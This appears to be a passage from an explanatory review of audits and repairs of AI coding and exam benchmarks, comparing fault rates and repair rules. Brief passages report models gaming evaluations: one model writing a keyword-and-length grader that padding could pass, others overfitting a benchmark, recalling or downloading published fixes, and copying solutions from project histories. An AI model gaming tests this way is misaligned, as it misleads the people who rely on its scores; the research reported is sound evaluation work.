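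With Claude Opus 4.6, 68% of BenchGuard's findings on the revised BIXBench tasks at least partly matched the experts' revisions, but across all 50 tasks only 32% did (21 of 66). The share should be higher for ABA's major findings, since BenchGuard's total includes minor warnings. The manual review supports this, but the developers did it themselves, and none of the 12 benchmarks they sampled came from the medical or safety groups, where ABA reported the most faults.

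If between 50% and 70% of the flagged tasks are faulty, ABA has correctly identified faults in about 13% to 18% of all tasks. But it also misses faults, so a better estimate of the true share is

true share ≈ flagged share × precision / recall.

With a precision of 60% and a recall of 65%, the estimated share of faulty tasks is 25.7% × 0.60 / 0.65, or about 24%. This is close to the 25.7% flagged because the false alarms and missed faults nearly cancel out. The estimate is rough, partly because the published precision applies to individual findings rather than tasks, and a flagged task has 1.6 major findings on average.

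The overall figure could therefore be about right even if the audit wrongly flags many tasks. At 60% precision, about 3,500 of the 8,819 flagged tasks would be sound. A developer can use the audit to decide which tasks to inspect first, but shouldn't delete every task it flags.

### Why scores rise when flagged tasks are removed

Removing all the tasks flagged in the audits of recorded runs raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. This rise is weak evidence that the tasks were faulty. Suppose a model passes 80% of a benchmark's tasks but only 40% of the tenth that an auditor flags. Without the flagged tasks, its score is

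(0.80 − 0.10 × 0.40) / 0.90 = 84%.

Removing the flagged tasks would raise the score just as much if they were sound but difficult, and the same is true of the physics questions that experts removed from Humanity's Last Exam. ABA's definition of a minor fault makes such a rise more likely, because it includes tasks that a competent person can solve with extra work. On SWE-bench Verified, removing only the tasks with major faults raised scores by about five points, roughly half the rise from removing all flagged tasks.

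ABA considers a related objection, that an auditor reading recorded runs might simply flag whatever the agent failed. The auditor also flagged many tasks that the agent had passed, so it was not just flagging failures. But removing the flagged tasks would raise the average score even if they were merely harder than the rest. Repairing the tasks and running the models again is a better test of whether they are faulty.

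The changes in ranking also reflect small differences in score. After all flagged tasks were removed from SWE-bench Verified, one system rose eight places and another fell eight, but their new scores were only half a point apart. The top three systems kept their order.

### Faults confirmed by running the grader

An auditor can avoid much of this uncertainty by running a response through the real grader. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this for six benchmarks in *Veritas*. The paper is mainly about a tool that writes graders, but they first needed to know which existing graders they could trust.

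Agents' Last Exam, one of the six, has a separate grading program for each task. An agent read the programs for 82 tasks and reported 723 possible faults that might let a wrong response pass or make a correct one fail. A second agent tried to refute each reported fault and rejected it if there was any doubt, which left 158. The researchers could test 70 of these by running a response through the grading program.

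A fault counts as "confirmed" here if the real grader gave a specific response the wrong grade that the auditor had predicted. This happened in 36 of the 70 tests. Two predictions were wrong and one test failed to run. The other 31 tests were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks on the researchers' system. The 36 confirmed faults affected 27 of the 82 tasks. Including the surviving unconfirmed faults would raise the total to 62 tasks.

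In one confirmed case, the task was to assign transactions to customers, but the grader compared only five overall totals, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Another grader checked a survival analysis by searching the script for certain patterns, so it accepted a solution with random numbers in place of the survival times.

Running a grader proves how it scores a response, but it takes judgement to decide whether the response deserved to pass. That is easy to decide in these two examples but less certain for DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with handwritten graders. Zhang and colleagues removed one block of changes at a time from each DeepSWE reference patch and ran what was left. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these shortened patches still received full marks.

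The researchers regard every shortened patch as incomplete by construction, but a reference patch can contain changes that the instruction doesn't require, so a shortened version may still be complete. In their own work on Terminal-Bench, graders accepted 44 altered versions of the reference results, but the researchers found that 34 of these still met every requirement of the task, so only 10 revealed a fault. Some of the 36 DeepSWE tasks may therefore have sound graders.

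Removing parts of a correct solution can reveal only cases where a grader accepts incorrect work. That may be one reason Zhang and colleagues mostly found lax graders, while most of the faults repaired in SWE-Bench Pro were of kinds that lead graders to reject correct work.

### Can experts be left out?

Agents that can find faults in benchmarks might also be able to write and revise benchmarks by themselves. *EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) gave each of five models up to 16 hours per benchmark to build short substitutes for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each agent could see how seven models had performed on the original benchmark. It wrote about 50 new tasks with reference answers and a grader, compared how the new and original benchmarks ranked the seven models, and kept revising. The researchers then collected new answers from those seven models and from three that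 the agent hadn't seen.

Each of the ten new benchmarks was scored on how often it put a pair of models in the same order as the original. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The scores ranged from 41% to 69%, and Claude Opus 4.7 built the benchmark with the highest score.

Some agents fitted their benchmarks to the answers they already had. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's substitute for SWE-bench Verified ordered 90% of the visible pairs correctly during construction, but only 55% when the same models answered again. GPT-5.4 wrote a grader that rewarded keywords and suitable length, so text containing only the right keywords, an empty function and padding scored highly. Claude Opus 4.7 had to correct several of its own reference answers.

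Zhu and colleagues did not measure whether the tasks were valid. A sound set of tasks could rank ten models differently from SWE-bench Verified because it tests other skills, and a faulty set could match the ranking by luck, so the low scores don't prove that agents write bad tasks. The keyword grader is more direct evidence. It suggests that an agent working towards a target ranking may neglect whether its grades are correct.

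The graders that Zhang and colleagues generated had the opposite weakness and rejected many correct solutions. GLM-5.2 wrote them from the instruction and the starting environment, without seeing a reference solution. On Terminal-Bench, the graders from the researchers' own tool accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. An expert who tried a few correct solutions would quickly notice this.

The case for using agents as auditors is much stronger than the case for letting them build benchmarks alone. ABA's file-only audit costs about $0.60 per task, or roughly $20,000 for all 34,285 tasks. At one hour per task, an expert would need about 17 years of full-time work to do the same reading. An agent can also open every file for the last task as readily as for the first, and it doesn't take for granted the same steps as the task's author.

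Experts are needed mainly to judge whether a reported problem is a real fault and how serious it is. In the audit of Agents' Last Exam, 83% of the findings that the second agent rejected had mistaken intended design for a fault or overstated its severity, while only 4% relied on misread code or invented numbers. Similarly, in many of BenchGuard's unmatched findings, the model described the files correctly but objected to a choice that a scientist could defend. Deciding what a competent solver can reasonably infer requires knowing how people in the field work.

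Choosing a repair can require the same knowledge. The BIXBench task with two discarded samples can be fixed either by mentioning the removal in the instruction or by keeping the samples and recalculating the answer. Both fixes make the task consistent, but they produce different tasks, and the choice depends on why the author removed the samples. Tu and colleagues recommend that a person approve every such change.

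A sensible way to divide the work is to have agents read every task and test what they can by execution, then have experts rule on the remaining findings. The teams that audited SWE-Bench Pro and repaired Terminal-Bench both combined agents with human reviewers. Experts should also examine some of the tasks that agents judged sound, since ABA missed between a sixth and more than a third of the known issues in its three comparisons.

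## What later audits found in benchmarks that experts had reviewed

Software engineers checked the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro before release, and several groups have since audited both benchmarks. These audits are the best available evidence of how many faults remain after expert review.

### How developers screened SWE-bench

The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks collected from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers with Python experience reviewed a random sample of 1,699 of them. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had already labeled. Three developers separately reviewed each task. On a scale from 0 to 3, they rated the instruction for missing information and the hidden tests for unfairness to valid solutions. They could also report any other serious problem.

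OpenAI discarded a task if any of its three reviewers gave it a 2 or a 3, or reported another major problem. In one of OpenAI's examples of a faulty task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn complained that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test required the function to warn that the setting was due for removal, in wording the developers chose only in a later discussion. An agent that sees only the complaint could hardly produce that warning.

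This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of those were probably sound. OpenAI selected 500 of the roughly 539 remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified.

With the best scaffold OpenAI tried, GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new benchmark and 16% on the original. Part of this rise came from the new benchmark's larger share of quick tasks. But scores also rose among tasks that the developers expected to take equally long, most clearly among the quickest. Removing many impossible tasks would have this effect, but the reviewers may also have rejected the harder tasks within each group more often.

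The reviewers often disagreed, especially about the tests. To get reliable labels for training an automated reviewer, *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) kept only the verdicts on which all the annotators agreed, then removed apparent mistakes by hand. This left verdicts on the instructions of 1,076 tasks but on the tests of only 833. Judging whether a test will reject a valid solution seems harder than judging the instructions, perhaps because the reviewer has to imagine solutions that nobody has written yet.

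### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from limitations in the models or problems in the benchmark, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

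The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the instruction left open, as in pylint-4551. In 26, the tests checked behaviour that the instruction didn't mention, as in sympy-18199. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks the engineers found faulty are 16.4% of the full 500. By their standard, the true share is at least that high, since the audit didn't examine the other 362 tasks. Some of those may have unfair tests that o3 passed by guessing the expected detail or remembering the published fix. An audit of failures would also tend to miss tasks with lax tests, because models pass them.

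The 2024 reviewers started with very poor material, so they may have caught most of the faulty tasks despite missing 82. If all of the roughly 1,160 tasks they rejected were faulty, and 16.4% of the 539 they accepted were too, they caught 1,160 of 1,248 faulty tasks, or 93%. The true figure is lower if some rejected tasks were sound or if more faults remain among the accepted ones. When most of the original tasks are faulty, reviewers can catch a large majority of the faults and still leave one in six accepted tasks faulty.

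The same numbers help explain why a larger panel found more faults. If reviewers missed faults independently, three who each missed 41% would together miss 7%, and six would miss about 0.5%. In practice, extra reviewers help less than this because some faults are hard for anyone to see.

In the 2024 review, developers rated the instructions and the tests, but not the program that reads the test results and turns them into a grade. *UTBoost* (2025) found that this program misread many results. Repairing it changed the lists of graded tests for 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches that had passed.

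### Signs that models remembered the fixes

GPT-5.2 recalled the Django parameter `edit_only` and solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible, so OpenAI looked for more evidence that models had memorized the original fixes.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had access to the task's description, reference patch and tests, and had 15 turns to elicit details of the task from the model it was questioning. For the strongest results, a judge model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people then reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

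All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact fix for a Django login problem when given a short phrase from the bug report. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and fix when given only the task's identifier.

These examples show that the models had seen some of the solutions in training. They don't show how many of GPT-5.2's 31 surprising passes depended on memory. The model may have passed some of those tasks because the engineers were wrong to think them nearly impossible. The `edit_only` case is stronger evidence of reliance on memory, because the model mentioned the parameter while working on the task.

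### Other audits of the same 500 tasks

Three independent groups have also looked for faults in SWE-bench Verified, and their estimates range from about 5% to 23%.

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), the earliest of these audits, estimated for the research organisation Epoch AI that between 5% and 10% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems of the time had solved, and judged 14 of the 40 (35%) invalid. Applying this rate to all 85 gives about 30 faulty tasks, or 6% of the benchmark. They reached 10% by assuming the same rate among tasks that only one or two of the five systems had solved.

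Brand and Denain deliberately set a demanding standard for a sound task. For example, they counted one task as faulty because its issue mentioned only negative hours while its tests also covered negative minutes, though many engineers would expect a good fix to handle both. Even with this standard, they found a surprisingly lower rate of faulty tasks than OpenAI's 59.4%. Their sample of 40 has a margin of about 15 percentage points either way, which is not quite enough to explain the gap. OpenAI's larger panels may have noticed faults that Brand and Denain missed.

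In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) read the issue, the pull request and the surrounding discussion for all 500 tasks. They found a mismatch between the issue and the pull request in 68 tasks, or 13.6%. The share was 41.2% among the 34 tasks that none of 131 agents had solved, and 5.7% among those that more than 100 had solved.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for tests that reject reasonable fixes. Each model received only the instruction and the tests, and a task counted as faulty only if both models flagged it. Among tasks that people had already judged, which were set aside to measure accuracy, the models flagged 65 of 67 whose tests all three of the 2024 reviewers had considered unfair, and four of 94 that appeared sound. Across the whole benchmark, they flagged 117 tasks, or 23%.

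Aggarwal and Hu then checked the flags by having Claude loosen the unstated requirements in the tests. Of 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests on flagged tasks, 61% passed the loosened ones. Some of these patches may still be wrong, because looser tests also let through bad work. When they forced Claude to loosen the tests for 79 tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference between 61% and 29% is better evidence of unfair tests than the 61% alone.

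| Audit | Tasks examined | Tasks judged faulty | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 of the 85 that five systems failed | 14 | 5–10% (estimate) |
| OpenAI | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 | At least 16% |
| Wang, Xu and He | All 500 | 68 | 14% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 | 117 | 23% |

The figures of 14% and 16% cover different faults, so they don't confirm each other. In 30 of the 68 tasks Wang, Xu and He listed, the pull request introduced a bug or solved only part of the problem. Only one task is on their list because its tests require exact wording that the issue doesn't give. OpenAI, by contrast, attributed most of the faulty tasks it found to tests that enforce unstated details. Combining the lists would therefore probably give a higher total than either alone.

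### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Experts had revised this benchmark's tasks as well as screening them. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe in *SWE-Bench Pro* how people rewrote each problem statement, then added a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of functions that the tests would call. Engineers built the environments by hand, and reviewers removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

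Deng and colleagues also measured how the added requirements and names affected scores. On the same tasks, GPT-5 solved 25.9% with them and 8.4% without them, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% with them and 8.2% without them. The additions probably prevented many false rejections. But a detailed list of requirements also helps a model find the solution, so some of the gain may have come from making the tasks easier.

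Scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the tasks. An automated filter examined each task's instruction, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways.

In one review, AI agents with access to each task's code and environment investigated it several times independently. They could run the tests, study how models had failed and check whether nearby code cleared up an ambiguity. A researcher then read the summaries and made the final decision on whether the task was broken. In total, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

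In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each task. They formed an opinion from the problem statement, the tests and the reference patch before they saw the automated analysis, and they passed difficult cases on for further review. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. OpenAI summarised the two reviews as finding about 30% of tasks broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, one of the broken tasks came from the online library catalogue Open Library. Its instruction specified one space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instruction failed.

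### Where the engineers and the agents differed

In 74% of cases, the engineers' labels for the kind of fault in a task overlapped with the categories that the agents had assigned. This figure doesn't measure how often the two groups agreed that a task was broken.

The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), and the agents chose it in about 30 (4.1%). That gap of about 39 tasks could account for most of the difference between the two totals, though the agents may have considered some of the same tasks broken for another reason.

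The agents may have reported fewer weak tests because they studied how models had failed, and a weak test mainly shows up when a bad solution passes. The agents could also explore the code and find answers to apparent gaps in the instruction, which would have made them less likely to call a task broken. They gave a task several labels less often than the engineers did, possibly because they stopped looking after finding one convincing fault.

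The design of the human review may also have raised its total. The engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, so they had reason to expect a fault in each one. "Not broken" was not their most common label for any flagged task. The filter may have been very accurate, or the engineers may have been too ready to find fault. Mixing in unflagged tasks would have helped distinguish these explanations and also shown how many faults the filter missed among the other 445 tasks.

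Engineers are sometimes less strict than agents. Dan and colleagues report that when the benchmark's developers had agents audit a partly repaired version, engineers rejected the agents' flags on 45 of 200 tasks. In 26 of these, the agents had flagged the instruction for giving away part of the solution. An agent can easily spot text that resembles the reference patch, but deciding whether that text is an unfair hint or a necessary requirement takes judgement.

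### What audits can show about expert review

None of these audits compares tasks that experts reviewed with similar tasks they didn't review, and there seems to be no published study that randomly chooses which tasks get expert review. Without such a study, it is hard to separate the effect of the review from the quality of the original tasks.

The nearest substitute is a loose comparison with SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. Its tasks also come from existing issues and pull requests, but nobody screened them one by one. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used two families of language models to rate every test requirement in SWE-Gym. The ratings indicated that the tests would reject correct work in 82% of 726 tasks that an earlier study had marked as suspicious and in 37% of 1,149 others, or about 54% overall. Aggarwal and Hu's figure for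 SWE-bench Verified was 23%. Expert screening may well explain much of this difference, but the two studies used different procedures, and the tasks come from different projects.

A randomized test of expert review would not be very expensive. A developer could have experts review a random half of a pool of draft tasks, then have auditors check tasks from both halves without knowing which had been reviewed. With 120 tasks in each group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share of faulty tasks from 30% to 15%. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* puts human annotation at about $100 and just over an hour per task, so auditing all 240 tasks would cost roughly $24,000, plus the cost of the original review.

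The results also depend heavily on how a broken task is defined. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI reported 27% and 34%, and Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 35%. Dan and colleagues repaired or dropped 480 tasks (66%), but 223 of these needed changes only to grading files, and without them the share falls to 35%. The 66% figure is useful for estimating how much maintenance a benchmark needs, but it overstates how many tasks give misleading grades.

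Aggarwal and Hu's figure for SWE-Bench Pro is also less certain than the one for SWE-bench Verified. Their models caught 35 of 45 known faulty Pro tasks, so they probably missed others. But the two had no Pro tasks known to be sound, so they couldn't measure how often the models flagged sound tasks as faulty.

The fault rate an audit finds also depends on which tasks auditors check. In Wang, Xu and He's results, faults are far more common among tasks that no agent solves than among tasks that most agents solve. Auditing the tasks that agents fail is therefore an efficient way to find faults, but the fault rate among those tasks is a poor estimate of the rate in the rest of the benchmark.

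OpenAI has a commercial interest in the results, because its models compete on these benchmarks. It published the audit of SWE-Bench Pro in the same week it released its GPT-5.6 Sol model, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and 64 to 84 on other tests. When the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its index of coding agents, Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

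There are good reasons to believe OpenAI's main finding anyway. Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark a few weeks before the audit, though its reason was that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. More importantly, the team that repaired or dropped 480 of the tasks included one of the benchmark's original lead developers, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults. OpenAI had also criticised SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created itself.

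Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its conclusions about both benchmarks but not its labels for individual tasks. Other researchers therefore can't check whether they would judge the tasks the same way, or whether the 249 tasks that the engineers judged broken are largely the same as the 258 that Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI released all its reviewers' ratings, so Aggarwal and Hu could use them to test their method.

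### The case for writing tasks from scratch

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro both reuse code changes that developers made for other purposes. Their history shows how well experts can screen and repair such tasks, but not how well they can write a task, its solution and its tests together.

OpenAI argues that code changes reused from existing projects make poor benchmark tasks. Developers write issues and pull requests for one another, often during long discussions, so the description, final code and tests don't always match. A developer who adds a test usually wants to confirm that one particular change works, and doesn't need to allow for every other solution. Someone writing a task for evaluation can decide from the start what the tests should require and state it in the instruction.

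Writing tasks privately also makes it less likely that models have seen the solutions. OpenAI gives the example of GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, for which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI says this approach takes a lot of resources but is increasingly necessary.

DeepSWE partly tests this argument. Its developers wrote 113 coding tasks from scratch, with their own solutions and tests. *TestJack* audited passing solutions on several benchmarks and counted a solution as violating a requirement only if it failed a new test that the reference solution passed.

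| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Passing solutions examined | Share that violated a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Existing pull requests | 805 | 7.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Existing code changes | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | Written from scratch | 2,848 | 43.5% |

If these figures are right, purpose-written tests can still be much too lax. But the figures don't show that writing tasks from scratch makes tests worse. The DeepSWE solutions came from a range of models, while those for the other two benchmarks came from a single model. DeepSWE's tasks are also much longer than the typical bug fix in SWE-bench Verified, so each solution has more requirements to meet. If a passing solution has a 3% chance of violating each requirement that the tests don't check, it has a 14% chance of violating at least one if there are five such requirements, and a 46% chance if there are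 20.

*TestJack* also examined only passes, so it did not measure how often tests reject correct solutions, the fault that OpenAI most wants purpose-written tasks to avoid. DeepSWE's tests may be fair to unusual solutions but leave too much unchecked. An audit of the solutions that DeepSWE's tests rejected, using the same standard as the audits of the other two benchmarks, would help settle this.

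Experts wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam specifically to test AI models, and many of the answers were still wrong. Writing a task from scratch avoids the mismatch between an old issue and an old test, but it doesn't prevent mistakes in the answer key.

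## Repairing tasks and measuring the effect on scores

After an audit finds a faulty task, the benchmark's maintainers can keep it, repair it or discard it. The best choice isn't always obvious. In pylint-4551, for example, a maintainer could add the function name that the hidden tests require, `get_annotation`, to the instruction. Correct solutions would then pass, but solvers would learn that they need a separate function for reading annotations, which would make the task slightly easier. The maintainer could instead rewrite the tests to check only the finished diagram. This would reveal nothing to solvers, but the new tests might accept work that the old ones would have rejected. Discarding the task avoids both risks but leaves the benchmark one task smaller.

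Teams that repair benchmarks set rules to avoid changing what a task measures. Three repairs from 2026 follow quite different rules.

### SWE-Bench Pro V2

In October 2026, Dan and colleagues released a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro. Of the 731 public tasks, they repaired 391, discarded 89 and left 251 unchanged except for improvements to the shared grading software. The new version has 642 tasks.

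Two audits followed some earlier rounds of revision. In the artifact audit, an AI agent compared each instruction with the tests and the reference patch, without running anything, and a person reviewed its findings. This audit flagged 161 tasks. In the failure audit, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 each attempted every task with two scaffolds. A language model then read the runs and classified each failure as caused by the model being tested or by the task.

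The failure audit flagged a task if the grader had rejected a patch that fitted a reasonable reading of the instruction. One example was the *vuls* task, whose hidden test accepts "Sample" but not "Sample.app". The audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the artifact audit had missed. Because it looked only for undeserved failures, it was little help in finding tests that accept incorrect patches.

Dan and colleagues' audits flagged a total of 200 tasks as possibly faulty, and 43 of them stayed in the benchmark unchanged. OpenAI's agent-assisted review of the same benchmark coincidentally also found 200, but those were tasks that a researcher had judged broken in the end.

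Twenty-three engineers ruled on the flags, each working in a programming language they use professionally. They spent 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task. They all applied the same criterion: if the reference patch adds a behaviour that a hidden test checks, the instruction must state that behaviour but must not explain how the patch produces it. They never changed a test to fit an instruction or rewrote an instruction to match a wrong test. If the fault was in the tests, they normally discarded the task.

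| Fault | Repaired | Discarded | How the engineers decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated requirement | 119 | 22 | Add the behaviour to the instruction; discard if the test depends on how the reference patch is written |
| Instruction contradicts the test | 10 | 5 | Correct a wrong instruction; discard if the test is wrong |
| Instruction gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | Delete the details and describe the behaviour |
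| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Discard, with one exception |
| Grading setup or environment | 228 | 19 | Repair scripts and settings; discard if the task still can't be graded fairly |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Various |

pylint-4551 isn't in SWE-Bench Pro, but under these rules the engineers would probably have discarded it, because its tests depend on the name of an internal function.

A final review of the whole set before release led to edits to the instructions of another 116 tasks, at least 99 of which neither audit had flagged. Most of the additions were short, such as an exact value or ordering that the tests already required, and some edits only improved the wording. Even so, given the number of edits, the two audits probably missed many small omissions.

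### Blind re-implementation

An engineer who repairs an instruction has usually studied the tests and the reference patch, and may not notice what the instruction leaves out. So Dan and colleagues gave each edited instruction to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch. This engineer wrote a solution from the instruction alone, and Dan and colleagues added the edit to the benchmark only if the solution passed the hidden tests.

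The check targets the kind of fault in the *vuls* task, which running the reference patch can't reveal. An engineer working from the original *vuls* instruction would quite likely have reported "Sample.app" and failed. The repaired instruction requires removing the ".app" ending.

One successful attempt is still limited evidence. If one in five competent engineers would misread an edited instruction, a single blind attempt has an 80% chance of passing. Three independent attempts would catch the problem about half the time. The check also can't show that an instruction gives too much away, since extra hints make passing easier. Only the rule against describing the reference patch guards against that.

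Dan and colleagues report on 27 repaired instructions. For 18 of them, every combination of model and scaffold had failed the task with the old version. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. Adding a requirement to an instruction always makes a task somewhat easier, so a rise in passes doesn't prove that the original was unfair. But when every system fails a task and then solves it after a short addition, the missing information was probably the main obstacle.

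At least one frontier system solves each of the 642 tasks, so none is impossible. Scores range from 87.2% for Haiku 5.5 to 99.4% for Claude Opus 5. The effect of the repairs alone cannot be calculated from these scores, because the set of tasks and the testing conditions changed at the same time. In particular, Dan and colleagues blocked ways of passing without doing the work, such as downloading the published fix, and this lowers scores while the repairs raise them.

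Another team had released SWE-Bench Pro Verified, its own repair of the benchmark, in September 2026. According to Dan and colleagues, that team began with public reports and outside audits, refined 102 tasks and checked its changes by running models on them.

Model runs are cheaper than engineers and easy to repeat, but their results are harder to interpret. The original fixes are public, so a model might remember one and pass even though the instruction still lacks a requirement. If every model fails, the task may be faulty or just difficult. An engineer who attempts the task blind is less likely to remember the fix and can explain what was unclear. The best check would probably use both engineers to test the wording and repeated model runs to find valid solutions that nobody anticipated.

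### Changing the test or the instruction

When Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench, they mostly followed the opposite rule. If an instruction and a test disagreed, they more often changed the test so that it accepted any correct solution. They argue that stating the test's requirements in the instruction gives the agent part of the solution, while a more flexible test leaves the task as hard as its author intended. Dan and colleagues object that weakening a test to fit an instruction changes what the benchmark measures.

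Both arguments are sound, but they suit different benchmarks. The tests in SWE-Bench Pro come from real software projects, whose developers decided what the program should do, so there is a good case for treating that behaviour as the requirement and adding the missing details to the instruction. Contributors wrote Terminal-Bench's instructions and tests specifically for the benchmark, so there is less reason to trust the test over the instruction.

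If a test checks behaviour that a user would care about, such as the name that *vuls* reports, that behaviour belongs in the instruction. If the test enforces an incidental detail, it is better to relax the test than to tell every solver about the detail.

Dan and colleagues' rule prevents engineers from lowering the standard, but the benchmark loses more tasks as a result. Buchanan and colleagues' rule keeps more tasks, but every relaxed test needs checking against wrong solutions as well as right ones. Some of the suggestions they received from users would have hidden a problem's symptoms without fixing its cause, for example by making a text pattern match more outputs.

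The company Z.ai had repaired 11 Terminal-Bench tasks in an earlier project, Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified, by changing their instructions. It also changed the environments of all 89 tasks so that they worked with Claude Code. On five tasks, it added a note that the agent couldn't read images and should use other methods. Many models can read images, so Buchanan and colleagues left such notes out and gave every agent the same task. But they adopted Z.ai's repairs on four tasks.

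Time and memory limits need a rule too, because a maintainer could make almost any task easier by raising them. Buchanan and colleagues generally raise a tight limit to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader need. If these need four gigabytes of memory, the limit would be at least six. Models may still run out of time or memory, but a known correct solution no longer fails because the computer was slightly slow.

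If a repair makes a task easier or harder, they record the change and don't adjust the task to restore its old pass rate. This is sensible because the old rate was partly due to the fault.

### HLE-Verified

Exam questions have no hidden tests to confirm a repair, so Zhai and colleagues relied on independent experts for HLE-Verified, their February 2026 revision of Humanity's Last Exam. In the first stage, outside experts judged each question's problem, answer and worked solution, and several models each attempted it eight times. Another group of experts then used all this evidence to decide whether to keep the question unchanged.

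Zhai and colleagues kept 668 of the 2,500 questions. They required positive evidence that a question's problem and answer were correct, and finding no mistake was not enough. They explain that a flawed question can bias comparisons between models, while leaving out a sound one mainly makes the benchmark smaller.

In the second stage, two expert teams independently repaired each question that seemed fixable. They corrected the problem first, then the solution and finally the answer. If a repair would have substantially changed what the question tested, they marked the question as beyond repair. A final group of experts chose or combined the proposed repairs, using the smallest edits that would work. This produced 1,143 revised questions.

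One of these, a chemistry question, used molecular masses that contradicted one another. The solver had to identify a lipid (a fatty molecule) attached to a protein, given that three copies of each together had a certain mass. With the original masses, no lipid fitted. The experts corrected the constants so that

3 × protein + 3 × lipid = 101,553 daltons.

The lipid's mass is then 1,501 daltons, which matches cardiolipin, a known lipid. The question now has an answer and still tests the same reasoning.

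The experts couldn't settle the other 689 questions. Zhai and colleagues published them separately, noting why each was in doubt and what expertise was needed to resolve it. This is more useful than deleting them, because a specialist can return to them later.

The 1,811 certified questions cover less of engineering and the humanities than the original exam did, because doubtful questions were set aside. The repairs covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where reviewers can check answers most reliably. Among the engineering and humanities questions that failed the first stage, reviewers marked about 70% or more of the problem statements as uncertain.

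Zhai and colleagues compared models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, with five attempts per question. Their "revised" group contains only questions whose problem or answer changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, repaired | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
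| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the gains as 7–10 points overall and 30–40 points on the faulty questions. Dividing the overall gain by the gain on faulty questions gives a rough estimate of the share of questions with faults that affected scores. For GPT-5.2, this is 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, and the figure is almost the same for most of the other models. This is well below the 46% of questions that they revised, because many revisions changed only the worked solution.

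The weaker models did surprisingly well on the revised questions. By the same arithmetic, Grok 4.1 Fast solved about 43% of the revised questions but only 24% of the others. The repair process may explain part of this. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence, and a wrong key is easiest to notice when several models agree on a different answer. The questions with corrected keys would then tend to be ones that most models can solve. Experts may also have accepted a mistaken answer because several models had given it, although the experts always made the final decision.

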